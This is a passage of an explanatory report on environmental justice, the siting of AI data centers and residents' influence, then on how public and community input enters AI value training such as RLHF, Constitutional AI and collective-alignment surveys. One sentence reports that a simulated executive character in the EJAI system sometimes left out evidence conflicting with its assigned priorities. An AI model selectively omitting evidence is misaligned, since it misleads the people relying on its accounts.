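Evaluations of federal policy are discouraging too. In *The Limited Effects of Federal Environmental Justice Policy on State Enforcement* (2009), the political scientist David Konisky found that the federal policy adopted in the 1990s had made little difference to how states enforced pollution laws in poor and minority areas. *Failed Promises* (2015), a book he edited, came to a similar conclusion about the EPA's permits, rules and enforcement over two decades. The 2025 repeals therefore removed policies that had accomplished much less than promised, but they also ended the chance to enforce those policies better.

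California has tried giving residents a bigger role. Under AB 617, a 2017 law, local air agencies work with committees of residents and others in heavily polluted communities on plans to monitor or reduce pollution. In West Oakland, a residents' group led the planning jointly with the regional air agency, which comes close to what Arnstein called partnership. But the committees can't refuse a permit, and the agencies make the final decisions on the plans.

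The limits of that arrangement were clear in Shafter, a farm town in the Central Valley. Committee members wanted advance notice of pesticide spraying, but the air agency had no authority over pesticides, and the county official who did would not provide it. California introduced a statewide notification system in 2025, which gave residents much of what they had asked for, though not through the committee's own plan. The committees' effect on air quality is hard to determine because the same law also subsidized cleaner equipment and tightened rules for some factories.

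Some of the clearest evidence of a fairer distribution of pollution comes from the Clean Air Act. Currie and colleagues credit the Act with most of the recent narrowing of the Black–white gap in fine-particle exposure, and its national limits apply whether or not residents have organized.

### Offering money instead of a say

A company could also pay people to accept a facility. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee tested this in Switzerland, where the government was looking for somewhere to store nuclear waste. When they asked 305 residents whether they would accept a repository in their community, 50.8% said yes. When the question included a payment to each resident, 24.6% said yes. In a second survey, of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013). The size of the offer did not affect acceptance.

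Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explain this as crowding out. People who would have accepted the waste as a civic duty no longer saw it as one once they were offered money. An offer may also make residents suspect that the site is more dangerous than officials admit. Either way, money offered on its own can look like a bribe. Community benefits agreements carry this risk if the company sets the terms before residents have had a say.

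The result may not apply everywhere. Saying yes in a survey commits no one to anything, and Swiss citizens are used to voting on such questions. Residents of a poor town with few jobs might take the money, but that would not make the deal fair. Voters in Nidwalden, the canton (a Swiss state) that contained one proposed site, rejected the repository in 1995 and again in 2002. A national law that took effect in 2005 then removed the cantons' veto.

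### When residents have real influence

Only about 15 of the first 75 cities in the Model Cities program shared significant power with residents, and all but one of them did so only after angry demands. In Philadelphia, one of these cities, officials wrote an application of more than 400 pages and asked community leaders to endorse it at a hastily called meeting. The leaders threatened a protest, won two weeks to review the application and rewrote its section on participation. Their organization got five of the 11 seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month for its own planners and organizers. The city could not send a plan to its council until the organization had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences, but the council kept the final veto.

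Arnstein concludes from such cases that partnership works best when residents' leaders answer to an organized community and have money to pay themselves and to hire and fire their own experts. Beierle and Cayford, in *Democracy in Practice*, later found that an agency's responsiveness and participants' motivation were also key to success. The National Research Council's 2008 assessment stressed that agencies should commit to using the results of participation. It also called the power to define the questions "critical", in a passage that FAS's *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking* quotes. If residents can discuss only the height of a smokestack, for example, they have no say in whether the plant is built.

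Public participation also tends to work better when it is more intensive. Among the advisory boards at eight sites where the Department of Energy was cleaning up hazardous waste, mostly from nuclear weapons production, the two that met for two full days every other month scored highest on the quality and legitimacy of their work. These findings are all associations, and agencies that already intend to listen may be more willing to pay for long meetings.

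The most polluted neighborhoods are most likely to lack money, organization and time. If influence depends on these resources, a right to participate will mainly help communities that could already defend themselves, unless the government also pays for poorer residents' lawyers and experts. New Jersey's approach depends less on organization, because the state must measure the existing burden and refuse some projects regardless of who participates. Residents may still have to sue to make the state follow these rules, as residents of the Ironbound are doing now.

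## Who decides on a data center, and what have residents won?

Local elected officials usually make the most important decision about an American data center when they vote on the zoning of its land. Where zoning already allows data centers, officials may not have to hold a hearing. Since 2024, residents have used hearings, elections, lawsuits and ballot measures to stop or delay dozens of large projects. Most of the places where they succeeded have roughly average incomes, and few are among the poorest or most racially diverse in the country.

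### From buying the land to the air permit

A company needs land, permission to build, electricity and often an air permit for its generators, and it usually asks for tax breaks too. The steps overlap, and the rules differ from one town to the next, but this is the usual pattern:

| Step | Who decides | Is there a hearing? | What residents can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | Company and landowner | No | Search property and company records |
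| Secrecy agreement | Company and local officials | Usually not | Request public records |
| Zoning | City council or county board | Yes for a rezoning, usually not if the rules already allow data centers | Testify, sue, vote officials out |
| Tax terms | State or local government | Sometimes | Oppose local tax breaks |
| Power contract | Utility, often with a state regulator | Sometimes | Join the regulator's case |
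| Air permit | State or local air agency | Sometimes, often only on request | Comment, appeal |

Companies often buy land through a shell company so that the seller won't raise the price for a famous buyer, which also keeps neighbors from learning who the buyer is. In Indianapolis, Google used a company called Deep Meadow Ventures to conceal its identity for nearly six months. A resident's public records request then led a local reporter to Google, according to *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), a study for the consulting firm Carbon Direct.

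Local officials often sign nondisclosure agreements that stop them from telling constituents which company is coming or how much water and power the project needs. Berkman Klein Center's *Why are communities pushing back against data centers?* (2026) quotes the researcher Ben Green, who complains that contracts are also secret, with "huge redactions" in the published versions. Officials may sign because they fear losing the project to another county, but then they can't consult voters about it. Monroe County, Georgia, refused to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

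Zoning gives residents their best opportunity to influence the decision. A rezoning changes what an owner may build, and state law generally requires public notice and a hearing before officials vote. But if the rules already allow data centers, a company can build "by right", with no special permit or vote. Companies could do this in Kansas City until the council tightened the rules in January 2026, according to Britschgi (2026).

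The site plan, which shows the layout of buildings and roads, comes after zoning. Officials have less freedom to reject it, because an owner whose plan meets the code usually has a right to approval. In Effingham County, Georgia, commissioners scheduled their vote on OpenAI's six-building plan for election day, and residents questioned the timing, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County to Vote on OpenAI Data Center Plan on Election Day* (2026). The commissioners approved a preliminary plan two weeks later. The company also needs a federal permit to fill 72 acres of wetlands, which gives opponents another chance to object.

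Officials can also refuse tax breaks, which makes a project less profitable without prohibiting it. Officials in Brazoria County, Texas, unanimously refused them for a proposed $3 billion data center, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *The AI Data Center Boom Is an Environmental Justice Crisis*. But many state tax exemptions go to any data center that qualifies, so residents have no local decision to contest.

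Residents usually have less influence over the power contract, which the data center company negotiates with the utility. Marquita Bradshaw, a Tennessee organizer, told a National Wildlife Federation panel that she began looking into data centers after the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, raised concerns about powering them. She found that some were already running.

The air permit can come late too. In West Virginia, residents learned of a 1,600-megawatt gas plant for data centers when someone saw a permit notice in the local paper. Even the county commission had not heard of it. By the time a notice appears, a company may already have spent heavily on the project. In Southaven, xAI ran its temporary turbines without an air permit.

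### Augusta and the evidence on who gets a hearing

Augusta officials first authorized Project Eisenhower, a 200-acre data center near Zakiya Mabery's home, in 2022 without a hearing. Mabery learned of it only after they had approved it, and says she would never have bought the house had she known. She complained to the planning commission in the summer of 2026. A hearing in 2022 would have left a public record for later buyers to find, even though they moved in too late to attend.

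The planning commission did get to consider a $2 billion campus in South Augusta, which may be a separate project. It recommended denial on November 23, 2026, leaving the decision to the city's elected commission (Duncan, 2026, *Commission vote looms on $2 billion South Augusta data center*).

ABC News uses data from Zoned Out, a tool built by Harvard researchers, to present Augusta as part of a national pattern in which Black communities are far less likely to get a hearing. Communities that had a hearing before construction were nearly 80% white on average, while those without one were roughly 60% people of color. Officials or companies blocked 66% of the projects that had a hearing, while 80% of the projects without one won approval.

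These figures support a narrower claim, because they cover people of color as a group, not Black residents in particular, and are simple averages that don't compare places with similar zoning. A project on farmland usually needs a rezoning, which requires a hearing, while one in an urban industrial district may need neither. American farm country is much whiter than the cities, so this difference in zoning could produce the gap even if no official withheld a hearing because of race.

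The gap would still be harmful in that case. The old zoning that put industry beside minority neighborhoods may now also deny their residents a hearing, which would be another case of "side-effect" discrimination. Researchers could test this by comparing projects of similar size on land with the same zoning.

The figures also don't prove that hearings themselves stop projects. When a company needs a rezoning, officials have to approve it, and their power to refuse may matter more than the hearing.

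### What residents have won

On November 3, 2026, local voters in 10 states decided 41 ballot measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centers in nearly all of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. A binding vote to refuse a data center gives residents far more power than a hearing, but few Black communities had such a vote. According to ABC News, the places that voted were on average more than 83% white and less than 5% Black. The move of data centers to rural sites doesn't fully explain this, since neighborhoods with planned data centers are on average about 60% white. State laws probably matter too, because they determine where residents can put a measure on the ballot.

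Other places have paused approvals with moratoria, usually while officials write new rules. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, list four in North Carolina. Orange County adopted a one-year pause and Durham County a nine-month one. Charlotte extended its moratorium to as late as October 2027, and Raleigh's council voted 7–1 in October 2026 to stop approving certain large data centers for six months.

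A moratorium can come too late to stop a data center that is already planned. When Effingham County's commissioners approved OpenAI's preliminary plan, they also postponed a proposed moratorium until January, as Van Brimmer (2026) reports in *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast*. The moratorium would apply only to future data centers.

Gutierrez examined 46 large AI projects that opposition had stopped or stalled between January 2024 and May 2026. Developers withdrew 20 of them before a formal vote, and officials rejected only seven. Brecher cites at least 75 projects blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026 alone. The two counts aren't comparable because Gutierrez left out smaller projects and those that failed for reasons other than opposition.

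A delay or withdrawal does not always permanently stop a project. Google withdrew its Indianapolis application minutes before the council's decisive vote, which let it reapply after three months. If the council had rejected the project, Google would have had to wait a year.

Residents have also reversed approvals. In Warrenton, Virginia, the town council approved an Amazon data center 4–3 in 2023. All four supporters lost their seats the next year, and a court later ruled the permit illegal. In Peculiar, Missouri, the aldermen voted 6–0 in April 2024 to rezone land for a data center. Six months later, anger over a secrecy agreement led them to remove data centers from the zoning code.

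### Who resists, and who succeeds

Geoff Holtzman, a philosopher and data scientist, found resistance to data centers in 19.0% of cases in the poorest quarter of host neighborhoods and 3.8% in the richest quarter. His *Data Center Blocking Ain't Class Warfare*, which he called a "non-rigorous study", matched 1,479 operating, proposed and canceled data centers with census data on their neighborhoods. He was testing a description critics often give of the movement, that it is comfortable homeowners protecting their views. Merchant (2026) published further figures in *Working class neighborhoods are resisting data centers*.

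The poorest quarter includes neighborhoods with median incomes up to $72,000, close to the national median of about $77,000. The age of the data centers may also explain some of the gap. Existing data centers are in richer neighborhoods than proposed ones, and companies built many of the existing ones before data centers became controversial.

Suppose residents everywhere resisted 20% of new proposals and none of the older facilities. If 80% of the data centers in the richest group were older, residents would have resisted 4% of that group's data centers. If only 5% of those in the poorest group were older, the rate there would be 19%. The real groups probably differ less in age, so age is unlikely to explain the whole gap in resistance.

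We also can't tell from a neighborhood's income who organized the protest. At hearings on new housing near Boston, homeowners spoke more often than other voters, and the same could be true in a poor rural county.

Da Costa's *Working-Class Neighborhoods Are Resisting Data Centers* reports that Holtzman also found that 28.2% of contested projects were cancelled, suspended or closed, compared with 5.2% of others. Resistance probably caused some of that difference, since companies have withdrawn in response to it. But projects with bad sites or uncertain power supplies are more likely to attract protest and also more likely to fail without it. The Harvard figure of 66% for projects with hearings is much higher than Holtzman's, which suggests that the Harvard collection over-represents the fiercest disputes.

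Gutierrez's findings seem to point the other way. Of the 46 stopped or stalled projects, only four were in areas in the top fifth nationally for their share of people of color, and only two were in areas in the top fifth for their share of low-income residents. If the projects were spread evenly, about nine would fall in each category. Gutierrez concludes that the communities most in need of protection are almost absent from the record of successful opposition.

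The two analyses are compatible because both mainly describe middle-income places. The median income was about $84,000 in the neighborhoods where Holtzman found canceled or suspended projects and about $82,000 in the communities Gutierrez studied. Gutierrez's study also has no comparison group of projects that went ahead. If companies proposed few large data centers in very poor or diverse areas, residents there had few to stop.

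Pittsylvania County, Virginia, is one of the exceptions. A developer wanted to build a data center there with a 3,500-megawatt gas plant. The typical neighborhood around the proposed site had a larger share of low-income residents than 86% of neighborhoods nationally. The Southern Environmental Law Center helped residents, and three days before the county board voted on the rezoning, it released a Harvard estimate of $625 million in health care costs. The board rejected the rezoning 6–1.

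### Where a refused project goes

Stopping a project protects the people who would have lived beside it, but the developer may build elsewhere. Mahoney reports in *After a white town rejected a data center* that developers failed to win approval for a large campus in a mostly white Georgia county, then proposed a similar one near a rural Black community in Colleton County, South Carolina. The South Carolina project would put nine data centers and two substations on woods and wetlands. Many residents who came to a church meeting about the plan had learned of it only a week earlier. A pastor whose church is within sight of the property hadn't heard about the plan until an activist called.

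The sequence fits displacement, but it doesn't show that the developers chose Colleton County because its residents are Black. They were working for the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which may have been looking for uses for its land. Local Progress (2026), an advocacy group, writes that companies often seek approval at several sites at once, expecting some to be refused. A refusal at one site shifts the burden to another community if the company needed only one site, but adds no burden there if the company already planned to build at both.

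Colleton County residents at least have a decision to contest, because the developers need a special exception to the zoning rules.

Moratoria could displace projects too. Raleigh, Durham County and Orange County are pausing approvals, so a company that wants to build nearby may turn to a smaller county with fewer staff. Researchers could measure displacement by following refused projects to their next sites, comparing the residents of the old and new sites, and counting the projects that never reappear. A statewide pause would at least keep a company from moving between towns in the same state. In June 2026, New York's legislature sent the governor a bill for a one-year statewide pause.

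### Community benefits agreements

Residents who can't stop a project, or who want what it offers, can bargain over its terms. The agency that runs Los Angeles International Airport wanted to modernize and expand the airport, and in 2004 it signed a community benefits agreement with a coalition of more than 20 community, labor and environmental groups. The agency promised to soundproof homes and schools, provide electricity at the gates so that parked planes could turn off their engines, reduce diesel exhaust from construction, and train and hire local people. The coalition agreed not to oppose the project and could sue if the agency broke its promises. Some of the promises depended on federal approval, because federal law restricts how airports spend their revenue.

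Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, population 3,000, rejected a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026). The developers sued, and the township settled and let them build. The settlement included about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and a community fund. Because it is a court judgment, the township can ask a judge to enforce it. But the township agreed to it under pressure from the lawsuit, and residents who opposed the project did not negotiate it. The Los Angeles coalition represented affected residents more directly and could offer its support in return.

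An agreement protects residents better if it sets measurable limits and dates, gives somebody the right to sue, and binds later owners and tenants. The last requirement is especially important for data centers because the company that signs may be a shell with few assets, and a different company may run the computers.

Communities also have to weigh what they gain against the tax revenue they give up. Crook County, Oregon, gave companies $29 million in property tax exemptions in 2024, while Meta, which has data centers there, had donated about $2 million to the county's schools over a decade, according to AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*. The county's loss could be less than $29 million, because some of the companies might not have come without the exemptions.

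### The case for faster approval

The Trump administration presents AI as a competition that the United States must not lose to China. It has told agencies to exempt data center projects from federal environmental review and pushed them to limit public comment. The campaign group Moms Clean Air Force is fighting an EPA rule that it says would let construction start before residents have had a chance to comment. Such changes leave most local zoning powers in place, but the administration has signaled that it is willing to use federal land and override states' objections.

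Developers also point to local benefits. A study ordered by the local development authority forecast that a data center in Statesboro, Georgia, would bring $1.2 billion of investment over ten years, according to Statesboro Herald's *Burkhalter data center forecast, by DABC-ordered study, to bring $1.2B investment* (2026). Much of such spending buys computers made elsewhere, so it is a poor measure of what residents gain. Still, in a January 2026 survey described in Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas*, 25% of Americans thought data centers were mostly good for local jobs, while 15% thought they were mostly bad. On the environment, 39% thought they were mostly bad and 4% mostly good.

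Another argument for by-right building is that companies can plan better if they know that meeting published standards is enough. Hearings can also give too much weight to people with the time to attend. These are reasonable objections to letting the size of a crowd decide, but they don't justify hiding a project from its neighbors. Officials could set firm deadlines for decisions and still publish a company's plans early. That might save time, since secrecy was the most consistent complaint in the seven disputes that Gutierrez examined closely. The argument about China supports building data centers somewhere in the country, but it isn't a reason to choose one county over another.

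### Bargaining with little expertise

Small rural governments often have to judge a project's effects on water, noise, taxes and the electricity grid without specialists on staff. The developer may negotiate such deals regularly and can afford a long lawsuit, as Saline Township discovered. Opponents in Pittsylvania County relied on outside lawyers and researchers, but not every county can count on that help. States could pay for independent experts, or local governments could charge applicants for them, as some already do.

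AI might help with some of the reading. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues built EJAI, a system that combines a map of data centers with a chatbot that cites its sources and notes where evidence is missing. Two simulated characters, an environmental advocate and a corporate executive, debate the same material. In a test with 21 questions, the retrieved evidence supported 98.4% of the system's factual claims, or 90.6% under a stricter standard. The simulated executive sometimes left out evidence that conflicted with its assigned priorities.

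The researchers then asked 15 people to act as residents preparing for a town hall meeting. Some checked the chatbot's claims but accepted the map's figures as official. Many recommended approval only with conditions, such as disclosure of water use. The test did not involve a real dispute, so it can't show whether the tool would improve the terms residents get. The tool's documents were also unbalanced, since 77 of the 107 came from technology companies. The tool can show residents that a project's water use is missing from the record, but they still need the company or their officials to disclose it.

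## Can affected communities influence what AI systems are trained to value?

People outside AI companies have changed a few of the rules that models learn from, but the companies decided which suggestions to use. Most of the projects that collected suggestions asked a broad public, not the groups that bear the most harm. Residents can vote out a county commissioner who approves a data center, but they have no such power over the people who write a model's rules.

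### Where outside values can enter

Outsiders can influence a model's values through preference data, written rules and evaluation. Preference data are people's choices between answers to the same question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them, and then adjusts the chatbot to score higher. The people who compare the answers have some influence over the result, and so do those who hire them, write their instructions and pick the answers they see.

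Written rules also shape what AI systems are trained to value. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic developed, a model makes many of the comparisons between responses itself, following principles such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." OpenAI's rulebook is called the Model Spec. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the unexplained choices of paid raters. That matters for a community with a grievance, because objecting to a specific principle is far more practical than objecting to 100,000 individual ratings.

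Developers evaluate a model to find out whether training worked. A harm that nobody tests for, such as the dialect bias that Hofmann and colleagues found, can persist through all the earlier steps. People who speak African American English could have suggested a test for that bias. But a test gives a community influence only if the developer retrains or holds back a model that fails it.

### How mild preferences can outweigh serious harm

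Suppose a chatbot can answer a question about a welfare benefit in two ways. Answer A is short but leaves out a rule that applies only to migrants. Answer B includes the rule. Of 100 people, 90 slightly prefer A because it is shorter. The other 10 are migrants who would lose money by following it. The table shows how much better or worse A is than B for each person.

| | Each of the 90 | Each of the 10 | Average of all 100 | Worst-off group's score |
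|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, if the loss is severe | +1 | −20 | −1.1 | −20 |
| Answer A, if the loss is moderate | +1 | −5 | +0.4 | −5 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A majority vote picks A whether the loss is moderate or severe. Averaging by strength picks A if the loss is moderate and B if it is severe, with the switch at a loss of 9. Maximizing the worst-off group's score picks B in both cases.

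Ordinary RLHF is closest to the majority vote, because raters usually report which answer they prefer and not how much it matters to them. The standard formula assumes that the chance of someone preferring A to B is

exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

where *r* is the reward model's score. If A wins 90% of the comparisons, the best-fitting scores put A ahead by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. The migrants' objections shrink A's lead but do not register as a warning.

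The next stage of training can make the majority's answer even more dominant. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from the original model. If the original model gave both answers equally often, the trained model will give A 90% of the time when β is 1 and about 99% of the time when β is 0.5.

People with weak preferences may choose less consistently, so the strength of a preference has some effect. If the 90 picked A only 60% of the time, A would win 54 of every 100 comparisons instead of 90. A would still win because each migrant's objection counts for at most one vote per comparison, however much money is at stake.

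Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, showed mathematically that a single reward model learns a weighted average of different groups' preferences. The model fits a group's preferences less well the more they differ from everyone else's and the smaller the group's share of the data. They also trained reward models on choices made by two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model correctly predicted 70% of the second group's choices. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing, while accuracy for the first rose from 67% to 72%.

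### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose training the model to do as well as possible by whichever group it serves worst. This resembles Rawls's priority to the worst off. Their formula is

max over π of [ min over *u* of *F*(*u*, π) − β × *D*(π, π₀) ]

Here π is the model in training, *u* is a group, and *F*(*u*, π) is the average score that the group's own reward model gives to π's answers. *D* measures how far π has moved from its starting point, π₀.

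The method does not require anyone to state their race or income. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each reward model on its own raters and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. After that, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest score and adjusts the chatbot to suit that group better.

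In a small test with movie reviews, 80% of the preference data favored cheerful text and 20% favored short text. Ordinary training produced cheerful but long reviews, while max-min training produced cheerful, short ones. In a larger test, GPT-4 judged answers according to each group's preferences. The max-min model beat the original model 57.5% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, the ordinarily trained model beat the original 55% of the time for the majority and 45% for the minority.

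That comparison overstates the new method's benefit, because the max-min model apparently learned from equal numbers of raters in each group. A model trained the ordinary way with equal numbers scored 56% and 52%, so a fairer estimate of the minority's gain is about 8 percentage points. The majority's score did not fall in this test, but the test used only 50 prompts and no real people.

Max-min training also needs enough data from the minority to learn that group's preferences. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that the method gave the minority worse answers as its share of the raters fell. The paper proposes learning traits that the groups share, so that the majority's data can help model the minority. A developer could also recruit more minority raters. Under max-min training, this would make the minority's reward model more accurate without giving the group more weight for having more raters.

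Two other problems are harder to fix. Adding the same number to all of one group's scores leaves its reward model's predictions unchanged but can change which group appears worst off, so somebody has to decide how to compare scores between groups. The method also groups people by what they like, not by what harms them. Raters who enjoy racist jokes could count as the worst-off group and pull the model toward their preferences, so somebody also has to decide which groups deserve protection.

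### A constitution written by the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let members of the public write the principles for an experimental model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The participants cast 38,252 votes on proposed rules for a chatbot and submitted 1,127 statements of their own. The researchers removed duplicate, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

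The researchers selected rules with strong support in both of two groups, rather than simply the most popular rules overall. Software sorted participants into these groups by voting pattern, and one was nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement, so 95% support in one group and 40% in the other would score 0.38. The cutoff was about 0.72, which prevented the larger group from pushing through a rule that the smaller one disliked. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule, but that description overlooks this protection.

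The protection works only for a minority large and distinctive enough to form its own group. Suppose the 100 people in the benefits example vote on a rule to keep answers as short as possible, and all ten migrants object while everyone else agrees. If the software puts the migrants in their own group, the rule scores zero. If it groups them with 30 other people, the rule scores 1 × 0.75 and passes.

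The final public constitution had 75 principles and shared about half its ideas with the one Anthropic was using for Claude. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on adapting to people with disabilities. The researchers started the vote with proposals that included prioritizing the needs of marginalized communities and respecting non-Western perspectives, but neither idea appears among the 75 principles. Anthropic's constitution had four principles about avoiding offense to people from non-Western or less industrialized cultures. The public version has general principles about accepting all kinds of people, but no equivalent of those four. An American sample could produce a broadly popular constitution that gives less specific protection to people who had no vote.

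The sample also left out some Americans. The survey company could not match the sample by race, and the researchers admitted only people who had recently read about or discussed generative AI, because earlier trials without this filter had produced poor data. The filter probably excluded many people who are subject to AI systems but know little about them. Huang and colleagues also chose not to analyze votes by demographic group, to protect privacy and avoid claiming to speak for any group, so the published analysis can't show whether, for example, disabled participants supported the principle about disability.

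The researchers then trained two otherwise identical models, one on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. Anthropic used little of this work in its products. According to its report *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), it added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

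### OpenAI's worldwide survey

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge specific answers instead of proposing rules. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on contentious subjects, with four possible answers to each. Participants ranked the answers, explained their rankings and wrote their own criteria for a good answer. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time.

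That figure is weaker evidence of consent than it seems. The reasoning model had already learned from data on human preferences, so its rankings may have matched the participants' more closely than if it had relied on the rules alone. An average can also hide a group that mostly disagrees. If 90% of participants agreed with the ranking 84% of the time and the other 10% agreed only 44% of the time, the average would still be 80%.

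Researchers and an AI system looked for disagreements and drafted Model Spec changes, which then went through internal review. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeted manipulation. It postponed another popular request, erotica for consenting adults.

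OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. This makes sense for setting one default for everyone, but it leaves out the objections that a harmed minority would raise. The company also did not check with participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

### Asking particular groups

A representative sample gives a group that makes up 2% of the public about 2% of the places. That is the right design for learning what the public wants, but researchers have to seek out members of an affected community to learn what a system does to it.

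*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind project, came closest to giving affected communities this influence. The researchers held discussions with members of four historically underrepresented groups in the United States to develop rules for chatbots. Participants talked through examples of a model's answers together, which can bring out reasons that a vote would miss. But underrepresentation is only a rough guide to harm, and the researchers did not recruit people because an AI system had wrongly accused them or denied them a loan. The project produced rules and a method for eliciting them, but no commitment by Google to train its models on the results.

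For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues gathered the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries, including representative samples from the United States and Britain. They recorded 8,011 conversations with 21 models and linked people's ratings to their backgrounds, so a developer can check whether a model that participants rate highly on average does badly with a particular group. They concluded that it matters which people set the norms for a model.

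The people who choose which answers raters compare also influence what a model learns to value. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. If all the candidate answers reflect similar values, a rater with different values cannot choose one that reflects their own. The researchers therefore prompted a model to write deliberately varied answers, and found that alignment methods then learned differing preferences better. Their Community Alignment dataset contains nearly 200,000 comparisons. Like PRISM, it is available to any developer, but its use is voluntary.

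Two methods from 2026 are designed to learn from people in the places where they use AI. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) describes a workshop in which participants designed ways for users to shape a model's values during conversations. This approach treats an answer that clashes with a user's values as a chance for the user to work out and express what matters to them. It could help someone whose chatbot keeps getting their culture wrong, but a job applicant rejected by an employer's model has no conversation in which to correct it.

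*Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) proposes training a model on what an online community already accepts, without asking anyone to rate answers. This could help communities that can't afford to collect preference data. But the posts that survive on a forum reflect its moderators' choices and the members who stayed. If harassment drove women away, a model trained on that forum would learn the norms of those who remained. The paper acknowledges this danger and recommends consulting the people involved before using the method in sensitive settings such as mental health forums.

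### Who wrote Claude's current rules

Anthropic relied on a much narrower group for the constitution it published in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five named people, several Claude models and many other contributors as its authors. Willison (2026) counted 15 outside contributors in the acknowledgments, two of them Catholic clergy. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* that it sought feedback from external experts and earlier versions of Claude, and that it expects to consult more experts in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology.

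Some of those experts may belong to groups that AI harms, but Anthropic says it consulted them for their expertise. Its announcement mentions no public vote like the one in 2023 and no consultation with an affected community.

In March 2026 Anthropic published what nearly 81,000 users of Claude had said about their hopes and fears for AI. According to its *Societal Impacts*, the company uses such research to change how Claude behaves. Even a sample this large can leave out the people who matter most for a particular harm. The respondents were volunteers who already used Claude, so the study would have missed people who avoid chatbots and many who encounter AI only when a bank or government agency uses it on them.

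### How much power participants had

The table places the projects on Arnstein's ladder.

| Project | Who took part | Why these people | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | To represent the public | Consultation |
| OpenAI's survey | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | To gather a wide range of views | Consultation |
| STELA | Members of four US groups | Their groups were underrepresented | Consultation |
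| PRISM | 1,500 people from 75 countries | Range, plus representative US and British samples | Consultation, by researchers |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | To represent each country | Consultation, by researchers |
| Claude's 2026 constitution | Outside experts | Expertise | Informing, for the general public |

Collective Constitutional AI is the hardest to classify. Participants' votes largely determined the rules for the experimental model, so they had considerable power over it. But the researchers chose the opening statements, the cutoff and the final wording. Participants were told in the instructions that they would play a part in decisions at a leading AI lab, but Anthropic alone decided what to use in Claude, so the process was consultation for the product that people use.

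Reaching the higher rungs of Arnstein's ladder may require a community to own the system. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) gives the example of Te Hiku Media, whose speech recognition project is run by and for Māori people. Masakhane, a community of African researchers, develops language technology for African languages. Projects like these come close to citizen control because speakers of the language decide what to build. But owning a speech recognizer gives Māori speakers no say over the large chatbots that many of them may also use.

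Communities have less protection when they work on a company's system. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which reviews earlier participatory AI projects, warns that organizations can take the suggestions they like while still controlling the agenda and ownership.

### Why companies keep the final decision

OpenAI argues that people who rank individual answers can't see every consequence of a rule. Its reviewers considered whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale manipulation, whether a model could reliably identify a user's intent, and whether a change was practical. For example, a survey participant may want help writing a tailored political message, but the people it is meant to manipulate may never know about it. In this case, the company protected outsiders from something many participants wanted.

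That is a good reason not to treat a survey as binding, but it doesn't explain why the company should be the one to weigh the risk, especially when it profits from the product. OpenAI could have shown the same evidence to the participants, or to people who had been targets of political manipulation, and let them reconsider.

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic want Claude to accept human correction even when Claude is confident that it is right, because training can accidentally give a model bad values. This safeguard would offer little protection if anyone could rewrite a model's values. But the argument supports having some legitimate overseer, and a public body could also fill that role.

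In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, one of the constitution's lead authors, gives practical reasons for a central document. Speaking for himself, not for Anthropic, he says many teams at a large company affect a model's behavior, and writing everything down in one place helps them notice contradictions. Publishing the document lets the public criticize it, tell intended behavior from mistakes, and choose between companies with different rules. That choice gives customers some protection, but it doesn't protect a tenant whose landlord uses a model to screen applications.

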